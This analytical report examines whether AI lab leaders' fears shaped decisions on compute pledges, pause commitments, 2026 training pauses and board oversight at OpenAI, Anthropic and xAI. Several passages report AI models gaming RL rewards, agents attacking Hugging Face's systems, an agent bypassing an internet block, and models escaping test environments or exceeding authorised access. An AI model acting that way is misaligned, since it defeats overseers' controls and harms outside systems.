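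Less than a year later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying that it would integrate the work into its other research. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get enough computing power. About six people familiar with the team then told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept its promise. They said its leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, although the team never came close to using the promised 20%.

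The amount of computing power OpenAI owed the team is unclear. One of Fortune's sources, cited by Quartz, said the company never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, a quarter as much. OpenAI had also promised a share of only the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its total supply tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), 5% of the 2023 amount would be less than 2% of the total after one year and about 0.6% after two.

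Under the less generous reading of the pledge, OpenAI owed the team only about 4% of the 2023 amount in the ten months it existed, so the team's failure to reach 20% doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word. The refused requests are better evidence that it did, because a company that meant to devote a fifth of its chips to this research had little reason to refuse researchers who were using far less.

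Fear of catastrophe explains why OpenAI made the promise, but not why the company didn't keep it. Anyone who expected extinction and thought this research might prevent it would have handed over the chips. The people who most clearly held that belief ran the team but did not control the budget.

Lawfare considered several possible explanations for the departures: the departing staff didn't believe their own warnings, OpenAI had already learned how to make any AI safe, or OpenAI had concluded that it would never build one clever enough to be a global threat. Altman can't have held either of the last two views for long, since his June 2025 essay on superintelligence contradicts both. Lawfare also argued that staff who believed their warnings would give up such good positions only if OpenAI had really abandoned safety work. That is too strong, because they had somewhere else to go. Leike joined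 Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

The best explanation that doesn't involve grand beliefs is that chips were scarce and ChatGPT's customers were paying for their use. Office politics probably mattered too. Sutskever, who led the team, had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Altman was back within days. That conflict would probably have hurt the team's budget whatever anyone believed about superintelligence.

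OpenAI later broke up another small group, the mission alignment team, which promoted the company's aim of building AGI that benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven members moved to other teams and that its leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist. A spokesperson attributed this to routine reorganisation, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Fast-growing companies often reorganise, so this case adds only a little to the evidence from the first.

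### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic promised in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It repeated the promise in the March 2025 version. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that omits the promise.

Anthropic argues in its 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. This is benevolent preemption again, used this time to justify dropping a promise instead of founding a lab. Amodei had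 expressed similar concerns in early 2025, when he said, in a remark quoted by TIME, that almost every decision he made was "balanced on the edge of a knife", because building too fast might mean losing control of AI and building too slowly might let authoritarian countries win.

Anthropic's announcement (2026) added more practical reasons. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act. But its quick tests of biological knowledge could no longer show that a model was safe and couldn't show that it was dangerous, and governments had moved slowly. Some of the security the old policy seemed to demand might also be beyond any single company. RAND had judged the highest standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic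 also cited "heightened competition".

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, by the second version of the policy, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They disliked the rewrite at first but changed their minds, because they think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep.

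In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz also thanks Anthropic for its honesty but thinks it broke a promise that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Evan Hubinger once scolded a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. He has since said he meant only that the lines were clear, not that the company could never move them. Mowshowitz doesn't find this convincing, and I don't think most readers of the original exchange would either.

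The escape clause doesn't fully answer him, because it covered emergencies in which a competitor had gone first. Anthropic may now go first itself, with two exceptions. It promises to delay if it has a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. That delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it lost its lead. It also promises to delay if all its main competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

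The critics worry more that companies can use "the others are worse" to excuse almost anything. If five labs each add two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, each can truthfully say that it adds little to the eight points from the others, yet the total is ten. Mowshowitz also expects Anthropic's reasoning to embolden companies that never wanted to slow down. Williams and Freund add that if the real problem is a lack of coordination, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

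In Habryka's metaphor, Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A binding pledge offers similar protection, and is most useful to a leader who may later find good reasons to ignore it. The rewrite gave up that protection by letting leaders drop the pledge when they find such reasons. Semafor reports that an Anthropic board member used the same image to defend the change as a way to avoid being tied.

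Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. The new policy dropped that threshold and kept a much higher one. This looks a little like NASA's changes to its engine standards, although Anthropic announced its change openly and published a report on the model's risks anyway.

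However, a strict pledge can bias the tests that are supposed to trigger it. Williams and Freund note that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic into very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Dropping the pledge removed the protection but also reduced that incentive.

A chief executive with no sense of mission would probably have dropped the pledge too. Keeping it was about to become expensive, competitors were close behind, and investors don't like a company that may have to stop work. Self-belief matters more in Anthropic's justification for the decision, because losing its place at the frontier would be bad for the world only if Anthropic does more good there than its replacement would. That may be true, but Anthropic is poorly placed to judge it.

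In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost.

### Musk and xAI

Musk undercut a safeguard that he asked others to adopt. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4, but he had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter came out.

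Musk said at xAI's launch in July 2023 that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. He thought the safest AI would be one designed to be as curious as possible, because it would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them. This is a weak basis for safety, because an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as biologists sometimes harm the mice they study.

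Musk's reasoning combined fear of AI with confidence that his own would be safer. Some evidence against that confidence comes from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified for Musk's side about safety at OpenAI. TechCrunch reported that, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This is one person's opinion, but she was there to criticise OpenAI.

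Commercial motives explain the founding of xAI just as easily. ChatGPT had revealed an enormous market, and Musk had no share in it. A six-month pause would also have given a newcomer time to catch up. The date of incorporation is consistent with this motive, but also with Musk sincerely wanting a pause, doubting that he would get one and preparing for both outcomes.

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist's editor that founding OpenAI, his earlier attempt to make AI safer, had ended up speeding up the AI race. He said he had backed the lab to offset Google's dominance but never anticipated the effects, including Anthropic's split from it. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports his conclusion that every path in AI now leads to faster development. He proposed that leading labs get a week or two to test one another's models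 before release, a much smaller request than the pause he wanted in 2023.

Musk has been feuding with Altman for years, so he has a motive to say he regrets OpenAI, but the remark also reflects badly on his own judgement. Founders who argue for preemption compare their lab with the existing competition and overlook the new competitors that the lab may produce. Musk helped create OpenAI to counter one company, and people who left OpenAI have since started Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI.

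### Which motives predict each decision

In the table, "yes" means that someone with only that motive would probably have made the same decision. Self-belief here includes the messianic belief and ordinary overconfidence in one's own judgement.

| Decision | Outcome belief | Self-belief | Money | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's alleged statement about safety review | Abundance: yes. Catastrophe: no | Yes, if he trusted himself over the board | Yes | Yes |
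| OpenAI's refusal of computing power | Abundance: yes. Catastrophe: no | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge | Catastrophe: only with self-belief | Yes, with fear of catastrophe | Yes | Yes |
| Musk's founding of xAI | Catastrophe: only with self-belief | Yes, with fear of catastrophe | Yes | Weakly, as he had no lab to fall behind |

Financial motives would explain all four decisions, so none of them proves that a belief made the difference. The record doesn't even show whether Altman's statement had a motive or was a mistake. For the computing pledge, it would help to know when OpenAI began refusing the team's requests. If it began before November 2023, Sutskever's vote against Altman that month can't be the reason, but a shortage of chips could be.

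As long as rivals are close behind, competition and Anthropic's belief in itself are both reasons for the company to continue developing AI. If it gained a clear lead, competition would no longer be a reason, and the company would have to delay, as it has promised, or find a new reason to continue.

Competition explains xAI's founding least well, because Musk had no existing lab that could fall behind. He could have acted on his fear of AI by funding other people's safety research, as he did in 2015. Instead he built a lab, which suggests that he wanted profits or control, or trusted himself more than the people already building AI, though the record doesn't show which.

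## Decisions in which leaders slowed down or held back

Financial motives explain a delay less easily than a hurried release, because a company that stops training a model or withholds a finished one gives its competitors time to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic each did both in 2026, so those decisions are the best place to look for evidence of whether fear of catastrophe makes leaders more careful.

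### Anthropic in the spring

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company also slowed its own work. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to earn rewards by tricks during reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. By spring Anthropic was producing RL tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month, and found problems in more than a tenth of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers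 to security and related work, because it thought well-resourced attackers might now target Mythos.

A chief executive who never thought about extinction might have done much of this, because a model that cheats at its tasks is a worse product and a stolen model is a commercial disaster. Withholding Mythos is better evidence of caution, since Anthropic had something to sell and waited. But Anthropic also had reason to worry about how the government would react to a powerful model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security concerns, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The order came too late to explain the April decision, but it shows that the political risk was real.

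### The summer pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The reasons were the attack and an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said the company could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was "Critical" under its safety policy. A model at that level can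 find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company planned to release the model soon, but to let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities at first.

Anthropic had a similar problem but was quieter about it. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, higher-risk RL on those models. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, so the pause began by about 10 August if "several weeks" means at least three. Yet on 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios'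 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's announcement four days later. Anthropic's statement is compatible with its pause, because it never stopped all its training. But anyone who compared the two companies' announcements that week would have thought only OpenAI had paused.

OpenAI paused again in September. On the 20th an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. AP instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

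Days later Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Yet at the start of the month OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, the original Astra had never gone after forbidden targets, while an older model had done so 56% of the time.

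### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must make AI more capable at a slower rate so that safety work can keep up. He said AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the July attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

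Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The essay in which he argues this begins with his hopes for curing disease and the death of his father from an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes in abundance and still asked for a delay, which fits the earlier calculation that the hope of paradise is a weak reason to hurry.

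His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators can check whether a company has slowed down, but giving them access doesn't require it to, so Anthropic had not yet promised to slow down.

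Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. A day before Amodei's essay appeared, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had already raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting. Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not commit him to any specific policy. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis also expressed support, but few people in government did. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has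 Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic about an industry-wide slowdown than the other company leaders. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model, Muse, over safety and security concerns.

### The six-week delay

In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

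Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time.

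Anthropic also made a unilateral promise to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei thinks everyone should wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He calls the 14-day rule an experiment and may lengthen it. We would expect this gap from a leader who wants to slow down but fears falling behind, and also from one who wants credit for caution without slowing down much.

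On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. They also wrote that the September pause had been a real competitive setback.

### Whether fear made the difference

Most of these steps followed an event that would have worried almost any executive. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to secure its research systems whatever Altman believed about extinction, because another attack could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and harsher laws. By August, American lawmakers had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act (described on Rep. Lieu's website). OpenAI's stated reasons concerned hacking and the control of its latest models, and none depended on a belief that AI could end humanity. Dyson similarly argues that when a danger is obvious, statesmen's own views have little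 effect on their decisions.

Altman had more discretion over the length of the August pause. He could have repaired the test environment and let the largest training run go ahead, but he held it back until 28 August. His own fear may have been one reason, and his employees' fear another. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people had already left, including the head of safety systems. A chief executive who cares only about money still has to keep researchers he can't easily replace, so their beliefs can slow a company down even if he doesn't share them.

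OpenAI was also following its own safety policy, first published in 2023, which required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The people who wrote the policy didn't yet know which model it would delay or what the company would lose by delaying it. If fear of catastrophe led them to write it, that fear affected the decision in 2026 even if Altman no longer felt it. Anthropic gave up some of the protection that comes from setting rules in advance when it dropped its pledge to pause.

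Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence here that a leader's own fear changed a decision, because Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. Anthropic also made the decision before it had public shareholders to impress. Tech Trenches found the delay listed among the risks to investors in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. However, Anthropic said there that it delayed to protect the model from theft, which any owner would want to do. Still, an executive without Amodei's fears would probably have tried to improve security while the training went ahead.

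Fear alone wasn't enough to make even Amodei slow down. He had warned of catastrophe for years while building larger models. The difference in 2026 was new evidence, including the July attack and the speed of AI research. His fear may have made him react more strongly to that evidence than another executive would have.

Comparing companies doesn't settle the question either. Of the five company heads discussed most in this report, all but Zuckerberg have publicly warned of extinction. The two companies known to have paused training, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both run by men who have. That looks like support for the idea that fear produces caution. But if two of the five companies had paused at random, the chance that neither would be Zuckerberg's is:

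(4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 60%

OpenAI and Anthropic also had some of the most capable models, which gave them more reason to be careful. Altman has recently said far less about extinction than Amodei, yet OpenAI was the first to announce a pause, which also fits poorly with the theory that leaders' beliefs drive these decisions. Zuckerberg, who sounds the least afraid, delayed a model as well. Meta had its own practical reasons for caution, since it had reported that its models tried to escape a test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

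### Reputation, rivals and cost

Restraint can also be good for business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A leading company benefits if everyone slows down together, because its competitors lose the chance to overtake it. Amodei presented this as an advantage of his plan, writing that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

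He also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop competitors from training models on the outputs of American ones without permission. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* presents these measures as part of his case that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. The measures follow from his fear of authoritarian governments, but they would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

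Tech Trenches objects instead that nobody outside Anthropic can check the six-week delay. Anthropic chose the original date and will decide when the model is safe enough to train. Meanwhile, it released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's second essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors were rewarding his caution.

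The companies reply that their delays were expensive. OpenAI says that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Neither company has given dollar figures. Anthropic's prospectus, which warned investors that safety measures could reduce revenue, is somewhat better evidence than the essays because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

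Some of the delays may have been smaller sacrifices than they seem. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, Siddiqui reported. When a company that short of computing power pauses training, it can use the freed chips to serve paying customers. That can't explain the August pause, because the shortage came from demand for Astra, which OpenAI had not released by then.

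When a company delays a model on its own, that is better evidence of sincere concern than a call for everyone to slow down, because only the solo delay puts the company's lead at risk. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for months is therefore stronger evidence than either of Amodei's essays. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also strong evidence, although the company had another possible reason, since a model that exceeds its authority could have embarrassed it or exposed it to lawsuits.

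Critics who share Amodei's fear think he has done too little. He calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice if Anthropic can't build it safely. The promise takes effect only if Amodei changes his mind, and he now has public shareholders who would lose a lot of money if he did.

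## Boards and ownership as a check on leaders

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. A board of directors could reach that conclusion even if he didn't. Its ability to act would depend on who can dismiss the leader, who can stop a release, and who learns of problems without the leader's consent.

Research on takeovers suggests that boards dominated by outsiders can restrain overconfident executives. OpenAI had such a board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

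### The dismissal of Altman

At the time of the dismissal, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's board governed everything the company did, and shareholders could not vote the directors out. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares in the company, according to OpenAI's announcement of the dismissal (OpenAI, 2023).

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman from his job and from the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman and made Murati interim chief executive.

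Their stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board's ability to do its job. They gave no examples. Brockman quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left, including the director of research.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no board seat, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. They also reportedly asked Amodei whether he would take over and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, but he declined.

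On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By Tuesday night Altman had a deal to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new members joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

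Safety seems to have played only an indirect part in Altman's removal. Shear wrote that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner said later in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, his honesty mattered for safety, because the directors could not supervise precautions that he misdescribed.

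Toner and McCauley were among several witnesses at the 2026 trial who testified to concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). In her deposition, Murati denied that Altman had told her the truth about a safety review, which is one example of what the board might have meant. The jury did not rule on whether the directors were right.

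### Why the power to dismiss him failed

The directors could remove Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. OpenAI was worth little without its researchers, and Microsoft could offer them jobs, computers and the right to keep using much of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that his company had helped OpenAI build giant data centres (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*).

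Employees had money at stake too. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Others may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or because their colleagues had. The directors made this worse by giving no details, which left employees who might have agreed with them with nothing to judge by.

The revolt is therefore poor evidence that the charge was false. Employees could distrust Altman and still prefer keeping him to seeing the company destroyed. Murati signed their letter despite her own doubts about his candour.

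The employees' threat to leave also undermined the safety case for keeping Altman out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directors put the risk of disaster at 10% under Altman, 8% under a more candid successor, and 12% if the staff moved to Microsoft, where no nonprofit would supervise them. Dismissing him would then lower the risk only if the chance of the staff leaving was below 50%. More than nine in ten employees were threatening to go, so a board that cared only about safety might have taken Altman back.

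### OpenAI since the restructuring

The crisis led OpenAI to try to restructure itself, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that plan after pressure from Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose offices supervise charities. Jennings agreed not to object to a revised plan under conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta signed a similar agreement with OpenAI.

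OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of it. Yet the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Those directors can dismiss Altman, so the foundation can still try to remove him, as the nonprofit's board did in 2023, but it now has to act through the company's board.

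The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the model satisfies the company's own thresholds. These powers are easier to use than the power to dismiss a popular chief executive, because blocking one model is a much smaller step and few employees would resign over a month's delay. The company's directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security.

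The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and cannot sit on the company's board. According to the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025), he can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the information its members regularly get, plus anything else they are given about safety. This access helps if the directors know about a problem. But if a chief executive misleads the directors, as Altman was accused of doing in 2023, Kolter may be misled too.

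The two boards also overlap. Within a year of the restructuring, only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who did not also serve on the company's board. Most of the foundation's directors could therefore be supervising themselves. The agreement addresses this with annual training on their separate duties, run by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

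The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. "Never" is too strong, since the board tried to in 2023, but its failure supports his larger point. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, saw two "silver linings" in it: the committee's power to halt a release, and the rule that directors must put the mission first on safety (in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*).

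The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, and the foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to surrender its right to appoint directors. But the California agreement does not require the Safety and Security Committee to publish its decisions, so outsiders may never learn whether the committee has refused a release or how often it has been asked to approve one in a hurry.

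### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This promise addresses the race described in the formal models. A leader who keeps it gives up the prize, so a rival doesn't need to cut corners to stay ahead. The promise also works against messianic belief, because making it means accepting that someone else could bring about the good outcome.

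The weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and no company has reason to expect its main competitor to declare it the safer of the two. Suppose Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI's leaders could put the chance at 40%, decide that Anthropic wasn't careful enough, or argue that OpenAI was just as close. Each of these opinions could be sincere, and they would come most easily to the leaders most convinced of their own importance.

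The 2025 agreements did little to strengthen the promise. Delaware's conditions say the company will use the charter's principles, and California's require it to publish them. But California's list of documents that the company can't amend without the foundation's approval doesn't include the charter. The foundation could still try to enforce the promise by replacing the company's directors, but it would then be asking employees and investors to help a competitor win, which would probably anger them more than Altman's dismissal did.

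### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In an ordinary company, shareholders can elect, remove and sue the directors, so the directors have good reason to favour profit. To counter this, Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and it was to choose a majority of the board within four years.

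Anthropic's board chose the first trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees now choose their own successors, who serve one-year terms. They must first consult the company's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust. Amodei therefore has a say in who supervises him, but no veto.

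The two original trustees who knew most about AI safety, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, left within a year. Later appointments include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

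Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined it. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have settled a split over a release but presumably not one over his own job.

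Anthropic also planned to issue a single share to a company formed by its seven co-founders, just before completing its sale of shares to the public. That share would carry 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). Each founder would have one vote on how to use it, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, so any four of them could decide. Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) points out that public investors could not outvote the founders even if they bought every share on the market.

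The trust could remove Dario Amodei only through the board, because it has no direct power to dismiss a chief executive, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten version of an AP story, reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors, the shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. A board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to the seventh director's appointment or removal. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

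If the three shareholder-elected directors backed Amodei, the trust's three directors would need the seventh director's vote to dismiss him. The founders' committee would have accepted that director's appointment, and it could stop the trust from replacing the director for refusing. The trust formally chooses most of the board, but it may not have a dependable majority against the founders in a vote to dismiss Amodei.

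The trust can't stop a release directly either. According to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. OpenAI's structure looks stronger on this point because its committee has explicit power to halt a model.

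The trustees have a broad right to request information, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. But to request information, they need to know what to ask for. An engineer worried about a test result can help the trustees only if he tells them or they think to ask about that test.

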